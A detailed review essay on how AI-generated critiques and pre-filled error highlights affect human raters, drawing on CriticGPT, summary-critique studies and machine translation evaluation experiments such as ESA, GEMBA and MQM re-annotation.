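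Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a deliberate flaw. Six raters worked on each question, two per summary, one with AI critiques and one without. For the assisted raters, the software generated eight critiques, removed duplicates and displayed the rest with the model's estimate of how helpful each one was.

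Assisted raters found about 50% more flaws. On summaries written by the model, they found a flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unaided raters, and gave an average score of 4.9 rather than 5.6. They took slightly longer, mainly because they had more critiques to write. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but assisted raters also found more major and critical ones.

Some of the additional critiques could have been invalid ones that raters accepted from the AI. To check, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge the raters' critiques. They considered 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unaided raters' critiques, so the assistance did not make raters noticeably less accurate. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

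Assisted raters copied most of their critiques from the list. They copied about as many as unaided raters found altogether, and edited only 15.3% of those they copied. Their total was only about 50% higher than that of unaided raters, so they must have written roughly half as many critiques of their own. Perhaps the list contained flaws the raters would have found anyway, or perhaps they searched less. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to know which real flaws were missing from the list.

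### What the clickable quotations added

The critic in the main experiment didn't have to quote anything, and its critiques varied in how well they identified a passage. One quoted a full sentence about a man's sister and called it irrelevant. Another objected to "the last sentence", which a rater can find easily without a quotation. A third contained only the claim that the answer was incorrect. Many critiques were about information missing from the summary, so there was no passage to quote.

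For the side experiment with clickable quotations, Saunders and colleagues retrained the model to quote passages from the summary or the source with each critique. They also tried a much simpler method, in which the software highlighted the longest string of characters shared by the critique and the text. This saved raters almost as much time as the model's quotations did.

The simple method probably worked because critiques tend to repeat the words they criticize. One misleading summary claimed that a ministry in Azerbaijan works to prevent "criminal offenses by the judges and ministry staff". The source did not indicate that the ministry has any authority over judges. The unaided rater missed this, but the assisted rater copied a critique that denied the claim in the same words. A program can match those words to the summary without a language model. Developers could therefore add links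 to many existing critique lists without retraining the critic. Text matching would fail, however, for a critique that paraphrases the passage or merely calls the answer wrong.

Saving a little under a minute could be worthwhile. Raters in another early trial took about six minutes per summary, so the links may have cut the time by around 15%. But Saunders and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error for this result. Highlights also appeared only after a rater clicked a critique, so the experiment didn't test showing every highlight from the start, when they seem most likely to draw attention away from unmarked text.

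### How CriticGPT ties comments to code

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives an example of CriticGPT's quotations and comments. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted the line with this check and commented that it was insecure because a similarly named folder could pass. A folder called "/safedir2", for instance, begins with the same characters.

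McAleese and colleagues trained the critic with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model, which stands in for human raters in this method, learned from contractors' rankings of critiques of the same code. This training made the critic cautious, so it invented fewer bugs but also missed more real ones. To make its critiques longer without adding too many false flags, the researchers developed a search procedure:

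1. The software writes the marker that opens a quotation, so the critic has to choose a passage and comment on it. The critic does this four times, which produces four alternative critiques.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software removes the ending of each and writes the opening marker again, so the critic has to quote and discuss another passage. It generates four continuations of each critique.
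4. The software keeps the best two of these and continues for four rounds in total. This produces 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques.
5. The software chooses the critique with the highest total of reward score plus a bonus for each quotation.

A larger bonus makes the final critique longer, which raises recall but lowers precision. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five quotations per critique, and used the four-quotation setting for most of their results.

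The procedure makes quoting part of how the critic looks for flaws. A critic that would otherwise have stopped has to pick another passage and find something to object to, which could lead it to a real bug or to a trivial complaint. The opening marker alone doesn't guarantee that the critic copies the passage exactly. The procedure also favours flaws that one passage can show, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines.

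### What reviewers did with a pre-filled form

The reviewers who worked with CriticGPT were contractors from the group that helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. They could run the code and consult reference manuals.

Reviewers whose form was pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it. They less often edited a comment or added a new one. The frequent deletions show that many reviewers did not accept every comment. Reviewers may have added few comments because CriticGPT left few bugs for them to find, or because the pre-filled form made the review look finished. Unaided reviewers generally made fewer comments than assisted ones, and McAleese and colleagues consider this the main reason contractors caught fewer bugs than CriticGPT.

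McAleese and colleagues tested the critiques on two kinds of bug. Contractors created the first kind by inserting subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and they recorded a description of each. The researchers asked them to check that a critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. The second kind were ChatGPT's own errors that an earlier rater had noticed. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. ChatGPT's own errors were more realistic, but the test could include only those that a person had spotted.

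On the inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught substantially more than the contractors did. On ChatGPT's own errors, other contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them:

| Comparison | Share preferring the first critique | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone against an unaided person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT alone against ChatGPT alone | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
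| Person with CriticGPT against an unaided person | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

The first two results both round to 63% and can be confused. The paper's abstract gives 63% as the preference for AI critiques over human ones, while OpenAI's announcement gives it as the preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT. The announcement also says that people with CriticGPT "outperform" unaided people 60% of the time, but this figure too measures preference, not how often assisted reviewers found more bugs.

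The third result is hard to credit to the reviewers because their form was pre-filled with CriticGPT's critique. That critique alone beat the unaided critiques 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% after the reviewers had worked on it. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so other contractors' judgments do not clearly show that the reviewers improved the critique overall.

The reviewers' finished critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, meaning that they were about as likely to cover all the clear and severe problems, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Compared with critiques by unaided people, they were much more comprehensive but contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. CriticGPT on its own could reduce its false claims only by writing shorter critiques, which missed more real problems. Reviewers given a pre-filled form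 seem to have mainly filtered the critic's claims, which raises precision but does little to catch flaws that the critic overlooked.

### The 24% and 6% figures

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search procedure, on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that a first rater had called flawless.

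The 24% comes only from answers that the critic had already objected to, while the 6% comes from a test without that selection, so the difference doesn't show that critiques made raters four times as likely to notice a serious problem. If the critic detects serious problems better than chance, the answers it objects to will contain more of them than the rest, and even unaided raters should mark more of those answers down.

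An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose unaided second raters would mark down 60 of 1,000 supposedly flawless answers, or 6%, and the critic objects to 250 answers that include all 60. Unaided raters who reviewed only those 250 would mark down 24% of them. If raters who saw the critiques also marked down 24%, the critic would have picked out answers worth reviewing without helping anyone judge them. If the critic had instead chosen its 250 answers at random, unaided raters would mark down only 15 of them. If raters who saw the critiques marked down 60, the increase would be entirely due to the critiques, though false ones might have persuaded some raters.

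The true explanation is probably between these extremes. To measure the effect of assistance, researchers would have to show two groups of raters the answers that the critic objected to, and show the critiques to only one group.

SiliconANGLE (2024) made a different mistake by reporting that CriticGPT had found errors in 24% of the "flawless" data. The percentage applies only to the answers CriticGPT objected to. If it objected to half of the answers, for example, contractors would have confirmed a serious problem in 12% of the data.

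Even so, choosing which answers to review again can be valuable. McAleese and colleagues found that they could catch more problems, with fewer invented ones, by prioritizing answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly. This benefit comes from choosing what raters review, so it doesn't depend on how the software displays the critique.

### Finding flaws and choosing between outputs

Training often requires raters to choose the better of two outputs, and both studies found that critiques helped less with that task. Saunders and colleagues tried it first, using the combined judgment of five unaided raters as the correct answer. Critiques written by people significantly improved a single rater's accuracy, but those written by the model produced only small improvements that could have been due to chance. The researchers then asked raters to list flaws instead, partly because they expected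 the effect of assistance to be easier to measure that way.

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Seeing a critique of each solution did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect that the bugs were too hard to find for the critic, which was an early version without the search procedure. Attaching a comment to an exact line can't help if the critic has picked the wrong line or missed the bug.

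An experiment on format should measure how often raters give the right score or choose the right output, as well as how many flaws they find. A higher flaw count alone doesn't show that a format produces better training data, because the extra flaws may be minor ones that are easy to list but don't change which output is better.

### Why the two studies can't settle the question of format

It would be a mistake to treat the summary study as a test of critique lists and the code study as a test of quoted comments. Almost everything else differed too:

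| | Saunders and colleagues | McAleese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Summary of up to a paragraph | Short program, mostly in Python |
| Critic's training | Imitation of critiques written by people | Reinforcement learning from people's rankings |
| Critiques shown | Up to eight separate ones | One, with about four comments on average |
| Form at the start | Blank, with buttons for copying critiques | Filled with the critic's comments |
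| Time per output | Up to about ten minutes | Median of about 50 minutes |
| Main result | Number of flaws that raters found | Other contractors' preferences between critiques |

The main results are in different units, so finding 50% more flaws can't be ranked above or below winning 60% of comparisons. Both studies compared assisted raters with unaided ones, so each estimates the combined effect of the critic, display and form.

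The paper on CriticGPT also doesn't describe any highlighting in the code reviewers examined. Its illustrations show comments directly below the relevant lines, but the paper describes the experiment as placing the critic's text in the response form. If reviewers saw only that text, they still had to match each quotation to the code, and the format was closer to a list with quotations than to comments in the margin.

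Researchers could separate the effects of the two main factors, highlighting and pre-filling, by giving the same CriticGPT comments to four groups of reviewers. Two groups would see the comments attached to highlighted lines, and two would see them in a list without quotations. In each pair, one group would start with a pre-filled form and the other with a blank one. The results would show whether reviewers add few comments of their own because of the highlights, because of the pre-filling, or only when the two are combined.

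### Later studies vary what the AI shows

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that how a critique is presented could meaningfully affect raters' performance. It warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The more recent experiments mostly address this danger by changing what the AI tells raters, and they do not settle where on the screen a critique should go.

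The most informative experiment is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Raters judged whether individual sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. The researchers varied which of these elements the raters saw, testing ten versions, each with different raters.

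Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence helped them when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. The test was hard because it used the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident. On these, the AI alone was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when raters with quoted evidence judged these sentences and the AI judged the rest, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unaided and 87.7% when the AI judged every sentence.

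The result of this experiment concerns the quotations that come with a critique. The location of the sentence could not have made the difference, because every rater already knew which sentence to check. A passage from the source gives raters something to check for themselves, whereas a verdict makes it easy to skip the check. Every critique includes a verdict, since it claims that something is wrong, but software could show the highlighted sentence and the source passage first and the critique afterwards. The experiment did not test that order.

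As raters gained practice, the quoted evidence also stopped helping them, and versions that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. Many studies use a single session with inexperienced raters, which could make any format look better than it would be after months of use. Jain and colleagues also point out that people working with CriticGPT did not outperform the critic alone. That is true of comprehensiveness, but they reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did.

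*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with suggestions that raters could accept directly. The 410 participants labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions made them more confident but not faster, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to evaluate the model, its measured performance rose sharply, by as much as 0.56 for some labels on the F1 scale, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

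A label is simpler than a critique, so the size of this effect may not carry over, but the circularity does. If researchers assume that every critique raters accept identifies a real flaw, a more persuasive critic will look more accurate. This risk is greatest with pre-filled forms, where raters accept a critique by doing nothing. Researchers can avoid the problem by planting known flaws, as McAleese and colleagues did with their inserted bugs, or by asking people who haven't seen the critiques to judge the text.

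*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested assistance provided as separate text. In one of its two studies, some participants had to consider an AI system's arguments for both possible answers to a question before discussing it with the system. In the other, participants checked GPT-4's long answers through online research, and one group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to investigate its claims. The paper concludes that it is hard to meaningfully help people who already have an answer from an AI that is usually right. Raters who can see a reliable critic's verdict are in a similar position, wherever the verdict appears.

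In the small peer-review study described earlier, the four people who rated a paper using one shared AI critique reported less work but had reservations about the critique's reliability. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* treats giving raters enough support without influencing them too much as an open design problem. Since everyone received the critique as a shared text, the study can't show whether comments attached to the paper would have influenced them less.

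Critiques that compare two outputs are also harder to attach to quoted passages. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people wrote critiques of pairs of answers and cited evidence from the answers or the question. The researchers first tried fixed templates but dropped them because the writers found them inflexible and burdensome. Such a critique might accept one answer's reasoning and reject a specific step in the other, so the software would need to let a single comment link to passages in both answers.

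## Pre-filled error spans in the evaluation of machine translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have tested pre-filling more thoroughly than anyone else, because their raters already record errors by highlighting words. An AI critic can pre-fill highlights in the same format, and the software can log which ones the raters keep, change or delete. Each highlight gives the location and severity of a suspected error but no comment, so raters have to work out what is wrong.

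### Two ways of marking errors

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained rater highlights each error in a translation, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or punctuation, and rates it as minor or major. The rater does not score the translation. A formula does that afterwards, usually this one:

score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

A translation with two major errors scores −10. One twice as long with the same error rate scores −20, although it is no worse.

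Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, proposed a simpler method, ESA. Raters highlight errors and mark each as minor or major, without categorizing them. They use a [missing] tag for omissions. They then score the translation from 0 to 100, where 33 means that some of the meaning survives and 66 that most of it does. In one example, "I've entered the burrata dimension" was translated into German with "entered" meaning "typed in". The mistake affected two separate words, so the rater marked it twice. The MQM formula would have counted it twice, but the rater still gave the sentence 70.

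MQM requires specialists, who can cost twice as much as translators or bilingual speakers. They also work more slowly. Kocmi and colleagues found that raters' median times per paragraph averaged 49 seconds for MQM and 34 seconds for ESA.

### How the AI's marks get into the form

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) added an AI critic to ESA. The critic, GEMBA, prompts GPT-4 to list the errors in a translation, sorted by severity, with the category and the faulty words quoted for each. The software discards the categories and highlights the words. Raters can click a highlight to change its severity or remove it, and can add their own. To move a highlight, they have to delete it and mark the right words. They then score the translation without a suggested score from the AI.

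GEMBA's output is therefore a list with quotations until the software turns it into highlights. Researchers could easily show the list to one group of raters and the highlights to another, but none of the studies in this section included a separate list. The studies also can't separate the effect of highlighting from that of pre-filling, because a highlight in ESA is part of the rater's answer unless the rater removes it.

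### More errors in slightly less time

Zouhar and colleagues used English-to-German translations from the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Each of the 207 segments, which averaged 18 words, had 13 translations, one of them by a person. Raters can quickly find a listed error in a text this short, so a separate list might have worked almost as well here.

| | Unaided raters | Raters with AI marks |
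|---|---|---|
| Error spans per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Share of errors rated major | 37% | 46% |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Time per segment | 58 s | 52 s |
| Reported time per error span | 71 s | 31 s |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |

GEMBA alone marked 1.51 errors per segment, so the assisted raters' final count was close to the number pre-filled for them. They also gave lower scores than unaided raters, perhaps because the highlights drew their attention to errors.

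The unaided raters were a low baseline. They were eight bilingual speakers from the earlier study by Kocmi and colleagues. Ten translators in that study also used ESA on the same material and marked 1.00 errors per segment, while the professionals who had rated these translations for WMT under MQM marked 3.37. The count with pre-filling was therefore more than three times that of the bilingual speakers, but less than half that of the MQM professionals.

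*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of raters made a similar difference for English-to-Russian translations from WMT 2024. The original ESA raters marked 0.65 errors per segment and took 34 seconds on each. A new group with verified English skills used the same method and marked 3.34 errors per segment, but took about two and a half minutes on each. Some of the additional marks may not be real errors, since there was no list of true errors to check them against.

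### Why the time per error fell

Pre-filling saved six seconds per segment, or about 10%. Different people did the assisted and unaided work, so differences between raters may explain part of the saving. For comparison, in a test reported in *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), ten bilingual raters averaged 145 seconds per translation in one ESA tool and 124 in another, which Zouhar and Kocmi considered similar.

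The abstract of the pre-filling study gives more prominence to the time per error, which it reports as falling by half, from 71 to 31 seconds. Most of that fall comes from the larger number of errors marked per segment. If the assisted raters had spent 58 seconds per segment, as the unaided raters did, their time per error would still have fallen to 36 seconds (58 / 1.63). The figure also doesn't measure how quickly raters found errors, because GEMBA had already marked most of them.

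The 71 seconds is also inconsistent with the other results. Unaided raters spent 58 seconds per segment and marked 0.45 errors per segment, which is 129 seconds per error. Zouhar and colleagues may have used a median for this figure. Multiplying 71 seconds by 0.45 gives 32 seconds per segment, which is between the two medians Kocmi and colleagues reported for ESA: 29 seconds for all ratings pooled and 34 seconds when averaged over raters. The assisted figure fits the 52-second average, since 52 / 1.63 is about 32 seconds per error. If so, the halving compares two different kinds of average.

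The time per error, calculated the same way for both groups, fell from 129 to 32 seconds. Of that 97-second drop, 93 seconds came from the larger number of errors and only 4 from faster work, so the time per segment is the better measure of how much time pre-filling saves.

### Skipping segments without marks

GEMBA marked no errors in about 24% of segments. Raters left nearly nine in ten of these unmarked as well, and gave them an average score of 95. Zouhar and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had rated these segments and each had scored 100. All but one of the comparisons between translation systems came out the same. They estimate that evaluators could therefore save up to 24% of their budget by skipping such segments. The time saved would probably be smaller, because segments without AI marks tended to take slightly less time to rate.

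Skipping these segments means assuming that the critic missed no errors in them. Raters marked at least one error in 12% of them, or about 3% of all segments, and those errors would be lost. The true number of missed errors could be higher, because raters may have read unmarked segments less carefully. These omissions matter little for ranking translation systems, provided the critic doesn't miss more errors in some systems' output than in others'. They matter more if developers train a model on the individual ratings.

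### A planted error without a mark

Zouhar and colleagues also tested whether assisted raters notice errors that the AI hasn't marked. They replaced a few words in some translations with random ones and left the new words unmarked. For example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". GEMBA had correctly marked "He", which should have been "They", so the damaged sentence contained one marked error and one unmarked error. Each rater saw both the original translation and the damaged one.

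Kocmi and colleagues had already run the same kind of test with unaided raters, using both ESA and MQM:

| | ESA, unaided | ESA with AI marks | MQM, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the planted error | 56% | 71% | 76% |
| Scored the damaged version lower | 86% | 76% | 78% |

Raters with AI marks highlighted the planted error more often than unaided ESA raters, which suggests that the marks did not distract them. But they were less likely to give the damaged version a lower score, which suggests that some of them overlooked the error or thought it unimportant.

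The results for MQM help to explain this. In ESA, a rater can notice an error and lower the score without highlighting it, and many unaided raters seem to have done so. MQM calculates the score from the highlights, so an error counts only if the rater highlights it. ESA raters who were given AI highlights produced results much like those of the MQM raters, who had no AI. The AI highlights may have encouraged raters to highlight the errors they noticed, without making them any more attentive.

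The assisted raters' scores were less reliable partly because they left a smaller gap between the original and damaged versions, which ordinary variation in a rater's scores could more easily reverse. The assisted raters were not more lenient towards the damaged versions overall, since both groups of ESA raters gave these an average of 52.6. But they gave the originals lower scores, 75.8 instead of 79.5, probably because of GEMBA's marks.

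Random words in the middle of a sentence are obvious to anyone who reads it. The errors a critic misses in practice are probably subtler, such as a plausible but wrong technical term, so the test can't give a realistic value for *u* in the break-even model. It mainly shows whether raters read the unmarked text at all, and a substantial minority in each group didn't respond to the nonsense.

Raters also trusted GEMBA less after the document with planted errors. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before that one and 73% in the document just after. Otherwise, raters made about as many edits at the end of their work as at the beginning, which Zouhar and colleagues take as evidence that there was no automation bias. The steady editing is evidence against reliance that grows with practice, but raters who relied too much on GEMBA throughout would show the same pattern.

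### What higher agreement means

Two raters' scores agreed more closely when both started from GEMBA's pre-filled error marks. Zouhar and colleagues consider this a sign of quality, since raters who see the same errors should judge more accurately. When the researchers calculated scores from the highlights instead, the correlation between raters rose from 0.327 to 0.671, but they attribute that increase to the marks both raters had been given.

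The same objection could apply to the scores that raters chose themselves. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, warn that agreement may overstate quality when several raters have seen the same AI suggestions. They cite earlier work which found that people working alone tend to make random errors, whereas errors in pre-filled work are more systematic. Averaging over many raters reduces random errors but not shared ones.

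A simple model shows how much depends on the explanation. Suppose that each score is the sum of the translation's true quality, an influence that all raters share, and random error, and that these three are unrelated. Then:

agreement = (*Q* + *S*) / (*Q* + *S* + *E*)

*Q*, *S* and *E* are the variances of true quality, shared influence and random error. Treat the reported rank correlations as ordinary correlations, and assume that unaided raters have no shared influence. To match their agreement of 0.376, *Q* can be set to 0.376 and *E* to 0.624. AI marks could then raise agreement to 0.533 in two very different ways:

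| | Shared influence | Random error | Agreement | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters | 0 | 0.624 | 0.376 | 0.61 |
| Marks reduce random error | 0 | 0.329 | 0.533 | 0.73 |
| Marks mislead everyone alike | 0.336 | 0.624 | 0.533 | 0.53 |

Agreement is the same in both cases, but the ratings become more accurate in one and less accurate in the other. To tell the cases apart, researchers need ratings from people who never saw the AI's marks.

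Zouhar and colleagues had such ratings from the WMT professionals. Assisted raters' scores correlated with them at 0.29, compared with 0.24 for unaided raters, which suggests that the marks improved the ratings slightly. GEMBA alone reached 0.42, so the assisted raters may have improved just by moving towards GEMBA's judgments. GEMBA's figure may be inflated, because the researchers couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had been trained on the WMT data.

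The pre-filled marks may also have biased the raters. GEMBA, which runs on GPT-4, ranked a translation system based on GPT-4 first, and so did the raters who used its marks. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest combining marks from two different language models. They also advise against using pre-filled ratings to test automatic metrics, since the ratings would favour whichever metric supplied the marks.

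This bias also weakens their estimate that 2,000 assisted ratings rank the systems as accurately as 2,500 unaided ones. They measured accuracy by how well a sample reproduced the ranking that the same method gave on all the data, and their derivation assumes that no method favours a particular system. If GEMBA's marks always favour GPT-4, the bias appears in both the sample and the full data, so this measure counts it as accuracy.

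### Marks from people and from AI

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) studied more skilled raters in *MQM Re-Annotation*. Eighteen professional translators available to Google reviewed MQM error marks on news translated from Chinese into English or from English into German. The marks were the rater's own, another rater's, or from one of two AI critics, GEMBA and a version of Google's Gemini trained on earlier MQM data. The raters weren't told the source of the marks.

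| Origin of marks | Languages | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater | Chinese–English | 10.9% | 7.8% | 81.3% | 30.1% |
| Same rater | English–German | 10.2% | 6.4% | 83.4% | 41.0% |
| Another rater | Chinese–English | 25.3% | 12.8% | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| Another rater | English–German | 20.9% | 11.7% | 67.3% | 54.6% |
| AI critic | Chinese–English | 28.7% | 23.3% | 48.0% | 173.8% |
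| AI critic | English–German | 24.9% | 27.6% | 47.5% | 202.1% |

Percentages are relative to the number of pre-filled marks, so the last column can exceed 100%. Raters deleted AI marks only slightly more often than another person's marks, but changed AI marks about twice as often. They also added roughly two errors for every AI mark, which shows that experts keep searching after dealing with the pre-filled marks.

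The additions look large partly because the AI critics marked few errors. Working from scratch, the raters had marked about 270 errors for every 100 the AI marked. When they started from 100 AI marks, they finished with about 245 in Chinese–English and 277 in English–German. These totals are rough because they combine averages over different raters and texts, but they suggest that pre-filling hardly changed how many errors the expert raters marked.

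Zouhar and colleagues' raters ended up near GEMBA's total, whereas the experts ended up near their own usual total. GEMBA was one of the critics in both studies, so the difference probably comes more from the raters and their instructions than from the AI. A critic that marks three times as many errors as its raters can raise their total to its own level, but raters who would normally find far more errors than the critic still have to find most of them themselves.

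Even experts working alone seem to have missed many errors, since they marked 30 to 41% more when they reviewed their own annotations, although some of these additions may reflect a change of mind about what counts as an error.

To rule out agreement that came merely from seeing the same AI marks, Riley and colleagues also compared ratings that started from AI marks with ratings that only people had produced and reviewed. Starting from AI marks brought raters closer to these human ratings in every comparison but one, which was a tie. However, the raters who reviewed AI marks had previously rated the same segments from scratch. They may have remembered some of the errors, which could account for part of the improvement.

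Reviewing AI marks took 12% less time than rating from scratch in Chinese–English and 2% less in English–German. Familiarity could also explain part of this small saving. Experts save little time when they still have to find most of the errors themselves.

### False marks that raters kept

Riley and colleagues added false error marks to test whether raters accept marks without checking them. In one document per language pair, they marked random words that none of three earlier raters had considered wrong. They labelled each false mark a major error, gave it a random category, and mixed the false marks with those of the rater who had found the most errors.

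On average, raters kept 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. Riley and colleagues had expected them to keep almost none. Raters differed widely. The median rater kept 8.8% in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, but one English–German rater kept 78.8%.

A few careless raters therefore accepted a large share of the false marks. Project managers could use false marks like these to identify such raters, much as they already use planted errors to check attention. The acceptance rates come from only two documents. Raters may accept false flags from real critics more often, because a mark on a random word is easier to reject than one on a phrase that sounds slightly odd. It is also unclear whether highlighting makes false flags more convincing, since nobody saw the same false claims in a list.

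### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

Removing a highlight takes a click or two, but replacing it with a correct one takes longer. In MQM, the rater also has to choose a category for every new error. Beck and colleagues tested whether such extra work makes people less willing to reject an AI's suggestion.

The study's 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures in tables from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, but the researchers had prepared the values to control which ones were wrong. Half the participants only had to say whether the value was correct. The others also had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one.

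The participants who had to enter a value accepted more of the wrong suggestions but rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, a difference that disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the participants' characteristics and the time they spent. The extra work therefore changed the kind of mistake people made but left the total about the same. That change would still be harmful when raters review translations for serious errors, if missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm.

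The type of error affected detection far more than the extra work did. Participants caught 82% of values with wrong digits and 77% of values copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of values that broke the rules on which emissions to count. They could spot a wrong digit by looking at the table, but they had to understand and apply the rules to catch a violation. Similarly, a highlight might help a rater notice a misspelled name but do little for a rater who doesn't know the correct legal term.

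People who were sceptical about AI accepted fewer wrong values and were more accurate overall. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, and neither did whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Choosing and training raters may do more to prevent automation bias than paying them for accuracy, although the bonus was only £0.75.

### How accurate automatic marks are now

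GPT-4 is several years old, but newer language models still disagree with people about where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, Apple, 2026) compared four models with human raters. It measured agreement with two versions of F1, which combines precision and recall. One version counts a match if two marks share at least one character, and a stricter version counts how many characters they share.

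| Translations | Measure | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023, MQM | Any overlap | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| WMT 2023, MQM | Shared characters | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 |
| WMT 2025, ESA | Any overlap | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| WMT 2025, ESA | Shared characters | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |

On the 2025 translations, the models did much worse on the stricter measure than on the looser one, while people did about equally well on both. The models often marked text near an error that a person had marked, but they included too much or too little. An imprecise highlight could still save a rater some searching, as long as the rater doesn't assume it shows exactly where the error starts and ends.

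The models did better with major errors than with minor ones. On the WMT 2023 translations, they scored 0.31 to 0.43 for major errors, close to the 0.45 between two people. For minor errors, they scored 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.33 between people. Raters who trust unmarked text would therefore overlook most minor errors, which may be the only differences between systems when the translations are very good.

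The models could also miss a serious problem. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic. The human raters gave those translations zero, as instructed, but the models gave them high scores because the meaning was right.

Almaghout and colleagues had to correct the positions of the marks before measuring anything. Each model quoted the faulty words and gave their position as a count of characters, but at least 80% of the positions didn't match the words. The researchers searched for the quoted words and used the first match. A tool relying on the models' positions would have highlighted the wrong text most of the time.

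These results probably understate what a critic could do in late 2026. The four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, each worked from a single prompt, and most had little or no time to reason. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) presents ORBIT, a more elaborate system whose best version reportedly detects error spans as well as experts do at about a twentieth of the cost. The claim comes from ORBIT's own developers. Experts also often disagree about where the errors are, so a critic could match them and still leave many errors unmarked.

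### What WMT uses

The WMT campaigns of 2025 and 2026 both relied on people for their main evaluation. The 2025 campaign employed 158 raters over two months, and Almaghout and colleagues analysed its ESA ratings for 14 language pairs. The 2026 organizers used Pearmut, Zouhar and Kocmi's rating tool. Pearmut offers ESA with pre-filled AI marks as an option alongside ordinary ESA and MQM, so its use doesn't show that raters saw any AI marks.

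*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), from one team in the 2026 campaign, reports human evaluation results in ESA points. The team used AI systems to choose the best of many candidate translations. After testing these systems against human ratings from 2025, it relied on an overall quality score and used automatic error marks only to choose between candidates with nearly equal scores.

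## Highlights without comments: translators and crowd workers

A highlight without a comment shows where a problem may be but not what it is. Experiments with such highlights help separate the effect of a critique's location from the effect of its wording. Unlike the pre-filled error marks in the previous section, these highlights were only visual aids, so pre-filling can't explain the results. However, most participants corrected or classified texts rather than rating them.

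### How the translators worked

The most detailed experiment is by Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, and involved 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 of them corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Everyone translating into the same language received the same texts, in one of four conditions:

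- no highlights
- highlights from XCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had marked
- highlights on words where the translation model's own probabilities indicated uncertainty
- consensus highlights, on words that at least two of three other translators had changed

Each condition had only three translators per language. Sarti and colleagues measured the translators' speed beforehand so that each condition would have a fast, an average and a slow translator. A highlight disappeared when the translator edited the word.

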